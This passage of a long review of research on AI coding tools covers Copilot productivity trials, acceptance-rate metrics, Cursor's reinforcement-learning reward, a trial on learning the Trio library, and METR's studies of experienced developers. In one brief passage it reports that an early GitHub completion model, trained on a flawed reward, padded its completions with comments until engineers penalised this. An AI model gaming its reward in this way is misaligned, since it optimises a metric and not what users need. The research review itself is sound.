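This line does return positions. But every measurement correlates perfectly with itself, so the highest value in a correlation table is 1. The second comment left out the first one's instruction to exclude those 1s. Unless earlier code had removed them, the accepted line gives each measurement as the one most correlated with itself. Mozannar and colleagues use the episode to show how people refine a prompt, but they don't mention this problem.

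Seventeen of the 21 participants felt they had finished faster with Copilot. The study can't show whether they had, because nobody did the tasks without it.

### One web server and 95 freelancers

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) compared programmers working with and without Copilot. In May and June 2022, the researchers hired 95 programmers through the freelancing site Upwork and gave 45 of them, chosen at random, access to Copilot. Everyone had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that takes a request as a string and returns either the right file or the right error code. The project included twelve tests that participants could read but not change, and their time was measured until all twelve passed. Participants earned $160 if they finished within half an hour and $20 if they took more than two and a half hours.

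Thirty-five people in each group finished. Copilot users took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes the others took (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). The four slowest finishers all worked without Copilot, but the result holds when they are excluded. Copilot users were also slightly more likely to finish, though that difference could be due to chance. Participants underestimated the benefit, guessing that Copilot made them 35% more productive. Developers in METR's 2025 trial with a later tool instead overestimated their gain, according to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026).

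The experiment supports a large effect on this task, but the confidence interval is wide, and nobody assessed the code beyond the twelve tests. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Mozannar and colleagues also cite an experiment with 24 participants in which Copilot did not significantly change completion time, although participants preferred having it.

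### Three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses trials with 4,867 developers doing their ordinary jobs at Microsoft, at Accenture's offices in Southeast Asia and at an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company gave Copilot to randomly chosen people or teams before the rest. The main outcome was the number of pull requests a developer completed per week.

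Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails months later raised the figure to 42.5%. Because the invited group included people who never opened the tool, Cui and colleagues divided the difference in output between invited and uninvited developers by the difference in take-up. This estimates the effect on developers who adopted Copilot because of the invitation. They also gave more weight to the periods when take-up differed most.

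For those developers, pull requests rose by 26%. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%. Only Microsoft's result was statistically significant by itself. Accenture had abandoned an earlier experiment after a layoff that affected 42% of its participants, and its rough estimate was negative. Including that experiment lowers the combined gain to 21%. The evidence on quality was mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the code, but at Accenture the proportion of builds (attempts to compile the program) that succeeded fell by 17%.

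Seniority data came from Microsoft alone.

| Increase with Copilot at Microsoft | Junior staff | Senior staff |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 40% | 7% |
| Commits (smaller saved changes) | 21% | 16% |
| Builds | 29% | 13% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Still, juniors gained more than seniors on all three measures, developers newer to the company gained more than longer-serving ones, and less experienced programmers also seemed to benefit more in Peng and colleagues' experiment. Completion plausibly helps juniors more, because a senior developer is more likely to already know the function name it suggests, but how much more is unknown.

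### Why the gain was smaller at work

The 55.8% headline figure is a reduction in time per task, while the 26% figure is an increase in tasks completed. Cutting the time per task by 55.8% is equivalent to completing 126% more tasks per hour, so the fair comparison is between 126% and 26%.

Cui and colleagues point out that coding is only part of a developer's job. If Copilot cuts the time spent on a share f of the working week by 55.8%, as it did in the web-server exercise, and leaves the rest unchanged, a task takes 1 − 0.558f of its former time. Completing 26% more tasks in the same hours means that each takes 79% of its former time, so f = 0.37. Both results could therefore be right if about 37% of a developer's week resembled the web-server exercise. Given the uncertainty in the field estimate, anything from 10% to 57% would fit.

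Little professional work closely resembles the experiment's task. The freelancers had a complete written description, tests to check whether they were done, and almost no existing code to fit in with. Their pay rewarded speed. Simple web servers are also common in the public code GitHub used to train Copilot. An employee who adds a feature to a large product has to find out what the feature should do, learn how the surrounding code works, and get the change through review. If completion saves that employee an hour, they may not spend it on another pull request.

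### What the acceptance rate misses

Companies that sell completion tools have often judged them by the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept. The rate was about 25% at Microsoft and 34% in Mozannar and colleagues' study. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) makes a reasonable case for this measure, arguing that accepting a suggestion is an active choice and that developers' own reports of productivity closely follow the rate.

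But how productive people feel is a weak check, and the acceptance rate counts a suggestion as a success as soon as someone presses Tab. It would include the faulty expiry condition and all the code that programmers accept unread and later rewrite. At Microsoft, juniors accepted 25.2% of suggestions and seniors 24.7%, a negligible difference compared with the estimated gap in their output.

The acceptance rate also counts a closing bracket the same as a whole function. Developers at the software company ZoomInfo accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of suggested lines, according to *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), so they must have rejected longer suggestions more often. A company that tunes its model for acceptance will therefore get short, obvious suggestions. GitHub concedes that focusing on the rate risked this with the original Copilot. It now also measures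 how many accepted characters stay in the code, which is close to what Mozannar and colleagues had recommended, and reports a 20% improvement on that measure for its newer model.

A tool can raise its acceptance rate simply by keeping quiet when the odds are poor. In September 2025 the makers of Cursor, a code editor built around AI, explained how they train for this. Their completion model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day, and they use people's responses as training data. In the simplified version that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give, the model earns 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and gets nothing for showing none. If a suggestion has probability p of acceptance, showing it earns on average

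0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

points, so the model does best by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance. Cursor's engineers release an updated model to users, collect responses and train again, a cycle whose release and collection steps take up to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, people accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but were interrupted by fewer they didn't want. If the old rate was 25%, for example, the number of rejected suggestions fell from 75 to about 54 for every 100 the old model showed. Barke and colleagues' distracted participants would have welcomed that. But someone who saw only the acceptance rate couldn't tell whether the model had become better at writing code or was just showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

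Rewarding the wrong thing can also make completions too long. An early version of GitHub's training produced completions padded with comments until its engineers penalised the padding.

### Completion now that agents are common

Completion tools can also suggest changes away from the cursor. Cursor's Tab model can suggest a jump to another place in the code, and GitHub and JetBrains, a maker of programming editors, offer "next edit suggestions", which predict what the programmer will change next. For example, after someone renames a variable in one line, the tool can offer to update the other lines that use it. JetBrains made the feature generally available in version 2025.3 of its editors. The programmer still accepts or ignores each suggestion, so the level of delegation stays the same.

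Agents have meanwhile taken over much of the coding. InfoQ (2026) reports that Cursor had 2.5 times as many Tab users as agent users in March 2025, but twice as many agent users as Tab users by April 2026. These ratios don't show whether the number of Tab users fell. When GitHub announced its newer completion model, it still called completion Copilot's most widely used feature.

The best figures on how developers divide their work come from JetBrains Research's *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professionals from May to July 2026. On average, respondents said that agents had fully written 47% of their code in the previous month, and that they had written 38% themselves with some AI assistance and 27% with none. The shares add up to more than 100% because people chose from ranges. The survey didn't ask about line completion separately,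 but it belongs within the 38%, along with code that people wrote with a chat assistant's help.

JetBrains Research (2026) puts the share of developers who use agents every day at 68%, while Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found 40% in April. Most developers still write some code by hand or with assistance, and only about 22% have agents generate more than 80% of their code. That group includes about a quarter of senior developers and a smaller share of juniors, who are more likely to write code themselves with AI help.

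## AI as adviser: a trial of programmers learning a new library

At the advice level, an AI explains how something works, compares options or diagnoses a fault, and the person writes the code. Someone building the password reset might ask how long a link should stay valid, then write the expiry check by hand. Unlike completion, which mostly saves typing, advice saves programmers from searching and puzzling things out. But they also learn by puzzling things out, so the effect on what they know may matter more than the time saved.

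### One bug, two prompts

Trio is a Python library, a package of ready-made code, for programs that do several things at once. Suppose a programmer who is new to it wants a function that waits 2.1 seconds and then prints a greeting:

```python
async def delayed_hello():
    trio.sleep(2.1)
    print("Hello World!")
```

The greeting appears immediately, along with a warning that a coroutine was never awaited. The programmer could paste the function into a chat and write "fix this". The assistant would add `await` in front of `trio.sleep(2.1)`, and the function would work.

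The programmer could instead write "why doesn't this wait? Don't give me the code." A good answer would explain that calling an `async` function only creates a coroutine, an object that holds the work to do, and that `await` runs that work and waits for it to finish. The programmer would then add the missing `await`.

Both prompts lead to the same line of code, and the difference appears at the next error. To run the greeting alongside other tasks, the programmer hands it to a "nursery", Trio's name for a group of tasks that run side by side:

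```python
nursery.start_soon(delayed_hello())
```

This fails with an error about a coroutine object. Someone who asked only for the fix to the last problem knows that it was a missing `await`, and may well try `await delayed_hello()` inside the outer brackets. The program then waits for the greeting to finish and fails anyway, because there is nothing left to start. Someone who asked for the cause knows that the inner brackets create a coroutine, and can work out that the nursery needs the function itself, so the solution is to delete those brackets.

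### What the trial measured

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 52 programmers learning the Trio library. All of them used Python at least once a week and had tried AI coding assistants, but none had used Trio. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic's summary of the trial calls the group "mostly junior".

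Half of the programmers, chosen at random, had a sidebar chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It could see their code and would write the whole solution on request. The other half had the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run, and writing a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Participants received a flat fee of $150. They knew a quiz would follow, but were told to work as fast as possible. Nobody could use AI in the quiz, which had 14 questions on concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

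In two pilots, 35% and then about 25% of the comparison group used AI when they weren't supposed to. To keep AI out of that group in the main trial, Shen and Tamkin switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the other group about 65%. Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%, and Anthropic's summary gives the second average as 67%, but the paper's difference of 4.15 points out of 27 is 15.4 percentage points. Cohen's d, the gap divided by the typical spread of scores within a group, was 0.738. The p-value was 0.010, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur in about one trial in a hundred if the assistant made no difference. These figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 27 percentage points, so the trial is good evidence that people learned less with the assistant, but how much less remains very uncertain.

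The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the group without AI in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). Four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it, so the time limit may make the saving look smaller than it was. But writing questions for the assistant, which took some participants up to 11 minutes, used up much of the time it saved.

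The widest gap was on the debugging questions. People without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and they met many more Trio-specific errors, such as the coroutine warning and the nursery error above. Shen and Tamkin think people learned to debug by resolving these errors without help. This is plausible, though they didn't test it separately.

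### Six ways of using the assistant

From the recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 people in the AI group into six patterns of use.

| What people did | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code | 7 | 22 | 65% |
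| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to debug or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The twelve people who kept asking for explanations averaged 69%, slightly above the group without AI, while the other twelve averaged 33% (both averages are weighted by group size). Asking for one explanation wasn't enough for a high score, since 21 of the 25 people with usable recordings asked for at least one.

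Only the seven who asked conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves stayed strictly at the advice level. They ran into many errors, solved them unaided and scored about the same as people with no AI, and they may have finished a few minutes faster. The two highest scorers delegated more. They worked almost exactly like the people who had the AI write everything, except that they asked about the code afterwards. Whether people pasted the AI's code or retyped it made no notable difference to their scores.

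The participants who kept asking the AI for debugging used it to get problems solved rather than to find out what was wrong. This makes its help hard to class as advice, even if an outsider might say it was only diagnosing faults. These participants were the slowest and learned the least. *AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective* (2026) reports a similar pattern among students, in which those who persistently sought debugging help needed the most prompts and submitted the most versions of their code.

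An explanation also helps only if people read it. In *Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support* (2026), students looked first at the code in the AI's answers and typically ignored the text beside it.

### Whether the way of asking makes the difference

The trial assigned the assistant at random, but participants chose how to use it. About three-quarters of the participants had already used Python's built-in library for this kind of programming. Someone who already partly understood the subject could ask sharper questions and would have done better on the quiz anyway. Anthropic says the analysis of usage patterns does not draw a causal link. Each pattern included only two to seven people, so one unusual participant could change its average a lot.

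*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) assigned 54 computer science students a tool instead of letting them choose one, and had them build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some had an agent that edited their files. The rest had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only short explanations or generic snippets of up to five lines. The agent's users built a more accurate first version, but did much worse on questions about their own code (d above 0.80). When everyone then had to add features with only the chatbot, the agent's users did slightly better, helped by their better starting code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the chatbot's users did better.

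This supports Shen and Tamkin's interpretation, because the students didn't choose their level of delegation. It doesn't show that asking for a cause is better than asking for a fix, since the chatbot's users also wrote their own code, which may have taught them more than the advice did. Many students still wanted the agent. One agreed that the chatbot was good for learning but questioned why anyone would bother to learn what an AI could build.

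Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz minutes after the task, so the gap might have closed later. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested 55 students twice after they had solved three short problems in C. Students with ChatGPT earned 89% of the marks for their code, and those with web search earned 69%. On recall, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the web search group 53% straight afterwards. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%, so the gap remained, although two days is a short time in which to learn a library. By then, 12 of the 29 ChatGPT users couldn't recall a single line they had submitted, compared with one of the 26 others.

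*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports a smaller loss. Its 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, each wrote one short program alone and one with a chat assistant. The researchers then planted faults in both programs and in a third that the participant had never seen. Participants found 88.5% of the faults in their own code, 80% in the code they had produced with AI and 66.9% in the unseen code. The assistant saved them about ten minutes of programming, which seems worth the loss for a small function that nobody will need to change.

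By contrast, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that access to AI improved learning. In the experiment, 211 undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and wrote an essay. Those who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. But 61% of those who used it treated it as a tutor, and only 9% mainly had it do the work. The gains lasted for students who used it as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them, though students were not assigned a way to use it but chose their own.

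The mix of users could explain much of the disagreement. If the patterns in the Trio trial caused the scores, about 88% of the AI group would have had to keep asking for explanations to bring the group's average to 65%. Only half did, and everyone in the trial had been told to hurry.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming education with 1,069 participants. Using AI while learning made almost no difference on average to scores in exams that barred it (−0.06 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.24). The loss in the Trio trial is well outside that interval, so it probably isn't typical of a whole course, although the studies varied a lot. Students who could also use AI in the exam scored 0.76 standard deviations higher, which mostly reflects the help AI gave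 them during the exam.

The findings above concern skills that people have yet to learn. There is less evidence that AI erodes skills they already have. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study in which doctors working without AI detected adenomas, a kind of growth, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterward. Other changes over the same period could explain the drop. None of the programming experiments above followed experienced developers for long enough to look for a similar decline.

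### Catching bad advice

One participant in the Trio trial asked the assistant whether `trio.sleep` accepts fractions of a second, which it does. Suppose an assistant wrongly replied that it doesn't, and said the greeting appeared too early because the program passed 2.1 to `trio.sleep`. The programmer could change 2.1 to 2, run the program again, and see that the explanation was wrong because the greeting still appeared immediately. A programmer can usually test an explanation of a cause in a few seconds, whereas a bare fix lets them check only whether the program now works.

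People don't always make such checks. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 students read code with and without explanations from Google's Gemini. They reported checking the explanations against their own reading when the code was complex and trusting them when it was simple. Some read the explanation instead of the code. This is risky because simple code can also be wrong. The faulty expiry condition in the completion example was a single short line. Gemini didn't measurably improve comprehension, though scores were already near the maximum. With it, students responded 11.2% more slowly to a buzzer on the arm or shoulder, a sign of greater mental effort, but they didn't notice any extra work.

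In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, the assistant failed one of the three tasks on the first attempt in all ten of the researchers' trial runs. Participants ran the tests about as often on its code as on their own, so they don't seem to have used the time it saved to check more. Ten participants admitted to checking its code only superficially. One recalled thinking "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." Six described a loop in which they pasted in an error message, received new code and got another error. Asking for the cause or reading the library's manual can break the loop.

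Bad advice about design is harder to catch because the program may run perfectly. An assistant might recommend telling visitors that an address has no account, since this is more helpful, and tests written to match this advice would pass. The programmer would need another source, such as OWASP's guide, to learn that the message helps attackers. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) describes developers who talk through their own approach with the AI and then compare it with the alternatives it offers. It lists the risk that they take the AI's comparison as settled.

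### Understanding at higher levels of delegation

Once an AI writes most of the code, the person's main job is to notice when it is wrong, and the Trio trial found the largest gap in debugging. Reviewers are often in the same position as Oertel and colleagues' participants, who missed a third of the faults in the unseen program. They also raised more false alarms there: 12.7% of the places they marked were fine, compared with 2.4% in their own code. Reading an agent's edits closely seems to teach only part of what writing the code does. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students who accepted the agent's changes file by file understood their code better than those who let changes through automatically, but less well than those who used the chatbot.

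AI can also help people complete work they don't fully understand. In *ChatGPT* (2026), a study of ten developers changing unfamiliar code, two developers with AI succeeded despite understanding the program only moderately well, while all three who understood it equally well but had no AI failed. This is a clear benefit for the task itself, but it also means that a working change no longer shows that its author understands the code, which matters to anyone training junior developers.

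Practitioners in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reported accepting agents' code because it ran and putting off understanding it. When a bug appeared, some handed the diagnosis back to the agent and relied on tests to confirm the repair. That can work if the tests cover the fault. If they don't, someone has to judge whether the agent's diagnosis is correct, and by then there may be nobody on the team who knows the code well enough to do it.

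## Writing code together: METR's trials with experienced developers

When a person and an AI write code together, they take turns on one task, and the person reads nearly all of the AI's code and rewrites a good part of it. Each turn takes some attention, because the person has to write a prompt, wait for the answer and judge an edit that may span several files.

### One bug, in turns

Take the password reset site whose links fail for people with a plus sign in their email address. The programmer finds the function that builds the link:

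```python
def reset_link(user, token):
    return f"{SITE}/reset?email={user.email}&token={token}"
```

An address like `ana+shop@example.com` arrives as `ana shop@example.com`. The programmer asks the agent in the editor for a fix. The agent leaves this function alone and edits the page that receives the link so that it turns every space back into a plus. That would work for Ana's address, but an email address can also contain an `&`, which would cut it short. The programmer rejects the edit and asks for a fix where the link is built.

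The agent now encodes the address correctly. It also writes its own encoding function, although the project already has one, and rewords the email that carries the link. The programmer swaps in the existing function by hand, undoes the rewording and asks for a test with several awkward addresses. One of the addresses is invalid, and the programmer corrects it.

The programmer has written three prompts, waited three times and read three sets of edits to get a one-line fix and a test. The rule for when delegation saves time doesn't count the AI's working time. But in a session like this one, the waits are often too short to use for anything else, so they take up the programmer's time too.

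### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that timed this kind of work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, such as the machine-learning library scikit-learn and the Haskell compiler GHC. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

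Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed for each task. If it was, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none; otherwise they could use no generative AI, including completion. METR gave them the editor Cursor and basic training in it, and most used it with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time. They took each task through their project's normal code review and reported the time they spent before and after the review. The average task took two hours.

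Because the coin flip was for each task, not each person, every developer worked both with AI allowed and without it. A fast developer therefore lowered the times in both groups, so 16 people were enough for a usable comparison. Developers also wrote down the tasks before the coin flip, so its result could not affect how they divided the work. The company trials of Copilot counted pull requests, which can increase simply because people split the same work into smaller pieces.

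Developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, but chance had made them slightly harder: developers had forecast that they would take 116 minutes by hand, compared with 106 minutes for the other group. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression,

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 with AI allowed and 0 without, F is the forecast for doing the task by hand, and ε is the variation left over. The change in time due to AI is e^β − 1. The estimate of β was about 0.17, which means that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown could be trivial or severe. Three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

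Before the study, the developers predicted on average that AI would save them 24% of their time, so a task that takes 100 minutes by hand would take 76. After the study they believed that AI had saved them 20%, which would mean 80 minutes, but the measured time was 119 minutes. Becker and colleagues also offered 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts money for accurate predictions. On average, the economists predicted a saving of 39% and the machine-learning experts 38%.

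### Where the time went

The developers recorded their screens, and METR had people label 143 hours of video in segments of about ten seconds. After dropping broken recordings, cases of cheating and recordings that didn't match the reported times, Becker and colleagues had 84 hours left from 74 tasks. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and, to some extent, doing nothing visible.

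Developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's code and about 4% waiting. On a task that takes 119 minutes with AI, that is roughly 15 minutes, less than the 19 minutes lost. These activities therefore can't explain the whole slowdown, even if the AI's code saved no time. The percentages are approximate, partly because the labellers started with the shorter recordings.

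Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's proposals in Cursor. If a piece of code takes ten minutes to write by hand and the AI's version is usable 44% of the time, prompting, waiting and checking must take less than 4.4 minutes in total for the developer to save time. The real limit was lower, because accepted proposals were rarely finished. All the developers reported having to modify AI code, and 56% said they often made major changes. Three-quarters said they read every line. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before reverting everything and writing the solution by hand.

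### What might explain the slowdown

Becker and colleagues think that developers kept using AI when it wasted their time, though they were free to stop, because they overrated it and didn't notice the slowdown. This is the first of five causes of the slowdown, out of 20 candidates, for which they found supporting evidence.

Another explanation for the slowdown is that the developers knew their projects so well. AI slowed them down more on the types of task they rated themselves experienced in, and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. One said of a specialised part of the code that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". The same developers found AI useful for unfamiliar work. One who was new to Git hooks (scripts that run when a programmer saves or shares a change) thought the work would have taken three more hours without AI.

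The remaining factors are the size of the projects, the AI's unreliability and its lack of information about unwritten rules. Developers described edits in the wrong place and stray changes elsewhere in the code that they had to find and remove. One explained that a particular line had to stay for an odd case of backwards compatibility, which was information the model didn't have and was hard to put into a prompt. The agent that ignores the reset site's encoding function makes the same kind of mistake.

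Some explanations that would undermine the result look unlikely. The slowdown was 21% among developers who had finished all their assigned tasks, and 24% among those who used similar editors with and without AI. Inaccurate reporting doesn't explain it either, because the slowdown was 25% when measured by the length of the recordings and 24% when measured by the reported times for the same tasks. Labellers found AI use in only three of the 54 recordings of tasks where AI was forbidden.

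The slowdown may have other explanations. Some developers said they had overused AI because they were in an experiment, although those who reported using it normally were slowed down about as much. Developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when using AI, so they may have done more than the task required, but this difference could be due to chance. Only 44% had used Cursor before. More practice with it made no visible difference during the first 50 hours. The one developer with more than 50 hours was faster with AI, which might reflect skill that takes a long time to build, but this is a single case. Becker and colleagues stress that comparisons within so small a group are suggestive at best.

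The main result is more reliable, and is good evidence that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced developers down in large projects they knew thoroughly. Becker and colleagues say it is consistent with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The result also dates quickly. In the LessWrong post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a developer who took part in February 2025 remarks on how much more capable models had become since then, and can't recall using agents at all in the beginning.

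### Felt speed and measured speed

Developers believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time, but METR measured a 19% slowdown, a gap of 39 percentage points. No developer did the same task twice, so they had to guess how long each task would otherwise have taken. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which could explain part of the gap if easier work feels faster, though others noticed no difference in effort. After the study, 69% continued to use Cursor, which makes sense if they believed it saved them time or found the work more pleasant.

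The developers' forecasts tracked the actual times fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6. They also had some idea of which tasks suited AI, since they weren't slowed down on those where they expected to save a third or more of their time. But they were wrong to expect savings on almost every task. A developer who had used AI only for the most promising tasks might have avoided most of the slowdown.

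Subtracting 40 points from other people's estimates wouldn't reliably correct them, because the error doesn't always go in the same direction. The freelancers who built a web server with Copilot gained much more speed than they thought. The size of the gap in METR's trial may also be particular to its 16 developers, who gave their estimates in answer to a single question about all the tasks together, some of them weeks after finishing. The finding that confident, experienced programmers can mistake a slowdown for a speedup is harder to dismiss, and it is a reason to distrust any claim about AI's effect on speed that rests only on how fast people feel.

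### The second trial

METR started a new experiment in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) described the results the following February. By then many developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers in 143 projects. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and less mature. The design was much the same, with a coin flip for each task, but METR now paid developers $50 an hour.

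| Group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. The change since the first trial is clearer. Tasks with AI took 119% as long as by hand in that trial and 82% as long for the returning developers, a drop of 31% (roughly 5% to 50%, calculated from the two intervals). The returning developers therefore probably got more out of AI than the original group had. The comparison is imperfect because only ten of the original 16 came back, and they may have been the ones more willing to work without AI.

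METR called the new data an unreliable signal and began to redesign the study. Some people nevertheless presented the result as proof of an 18% boost in productivity, which METR had not claimed, according to the blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026).

### Missing people, missing tasks and overlapping agents

The trial needed developers who would do about half their tasks without AI, and fewer and fewer were willing. One participant in the first trial hesitated to return because "I really like using AI!" Another compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Developers who expect the most from AI are the most likely to stay away. If they do gain the most from it, those who remain will save less time with AI than developers in general. The pay cut to $50 an hour made this worse, since it left developers with less compensation for working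 in a way they dislike.

Participants could still withhold tasks. Between 30% and 50% told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. With AI, eight of them take 96 minutes each and two take 20 minutes each. All ten take 808 minutes with AI instead of 1,000, a saving of 19%. If the developer withholds the two tasks that suit AI best, the trial will measure a saving of only 4%, even if METR randomizes the remaining tasks properly.

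A similar problem can arise after tasks are randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the tasks that take longest without AI, the recorded times without AI will be too short and the results will understate the benefit of AI.

Running several agents at once makes it hard to define how long a task took. Suppose two agents run for the same hour, and each task needs 30 minutes of the developer's attention but would take 50 minutes by hand. A developer who records the full hour for each task will appear 20% slower with AI, while one who records only the minutes of attention will appear 40% faster. Someone who switches between tasks all afternoon may not know either number. Unlike the withheld tasks, this problem could make the estimate too high or too low.

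METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, and that its estimates were likely a lower bound on the benefit. The argument for a lower bound is convincing where it rests on the missing people and tasks. METR notes that these seem to be a minority, which limits the bias, though the missing people may include the heaviest users of AI.

The data contain some hints about how large the hidden gains might be. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who seemed to benefit most. These numbers are far below a saving of 18 hours out of 20, but nobody can check whether the withheld tasks resembled the submitted ones.

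It is also unclear how much a withheld task should count. If a developer would never have spent 20 hours on a task by hand but can finish it in two with AI, then AI has made a new piece of work quick enough to be worth doing, rather than saving 18 hours. That work may be worth much less than 18 hours of the developer's time. So even in a trial with no missing tasks, researchers would need to decide whether they were measuring time saved or value added.

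### METR's other measurements in 2026

Researchers can use transcripts of agent sessions to estimate how much time AI saves without making anyone give it up. METR (2026) studied 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its own technical staff. It treats the time saved as a soft upper bound on the gain in productivity, partly because people with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Someone who spends a tenth of the time on the tasks they give an agent does not necessarily produce ten times as much valuable work.

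METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported being three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times its value without AI. This fits the idea that people spend some of the saved time on less important tasks. METR's example is a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a long time but doesn't matter much to the project.

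The survey relies on self-reported gains, which the first trial showed can be wrong. Looking back, respondents put the gain in value in March 2025 at 1.3 times. That is close to the speed-up the trial's developers believed they were getting that spring, when measurements showed they were slower. The groups and questions differ, so this doesn't prove the respondents wrong. Seven people claimed gains of at least ten times on two or more questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier result. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been the most likely to respond.

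Other estimates from 2026 concern AI companies. Kwa (2026), for example, uses the amount of code merged at Anthropic to argue that agents have more than doubled what its researchers get done, though others at METR disagree. A company where everyone already uses AI has no comparison group, and its researchers could merge more code without getting more done if the code is just longer.

In late November METR tried to get around the refusals by giving everybody AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned each person Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its later Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Since everyone had the same task, nobody could hold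 back the work that suited AI best. But the pilot only compared the two models with each other on this task, so it can't show how much faster either is than working by hand.

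## Role reversal: how developers supervise coding agents

At the role-reversal level, an agent writes the code, but developers still make most of the decisions about the product. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, using a model to attribute each meaningful decision to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

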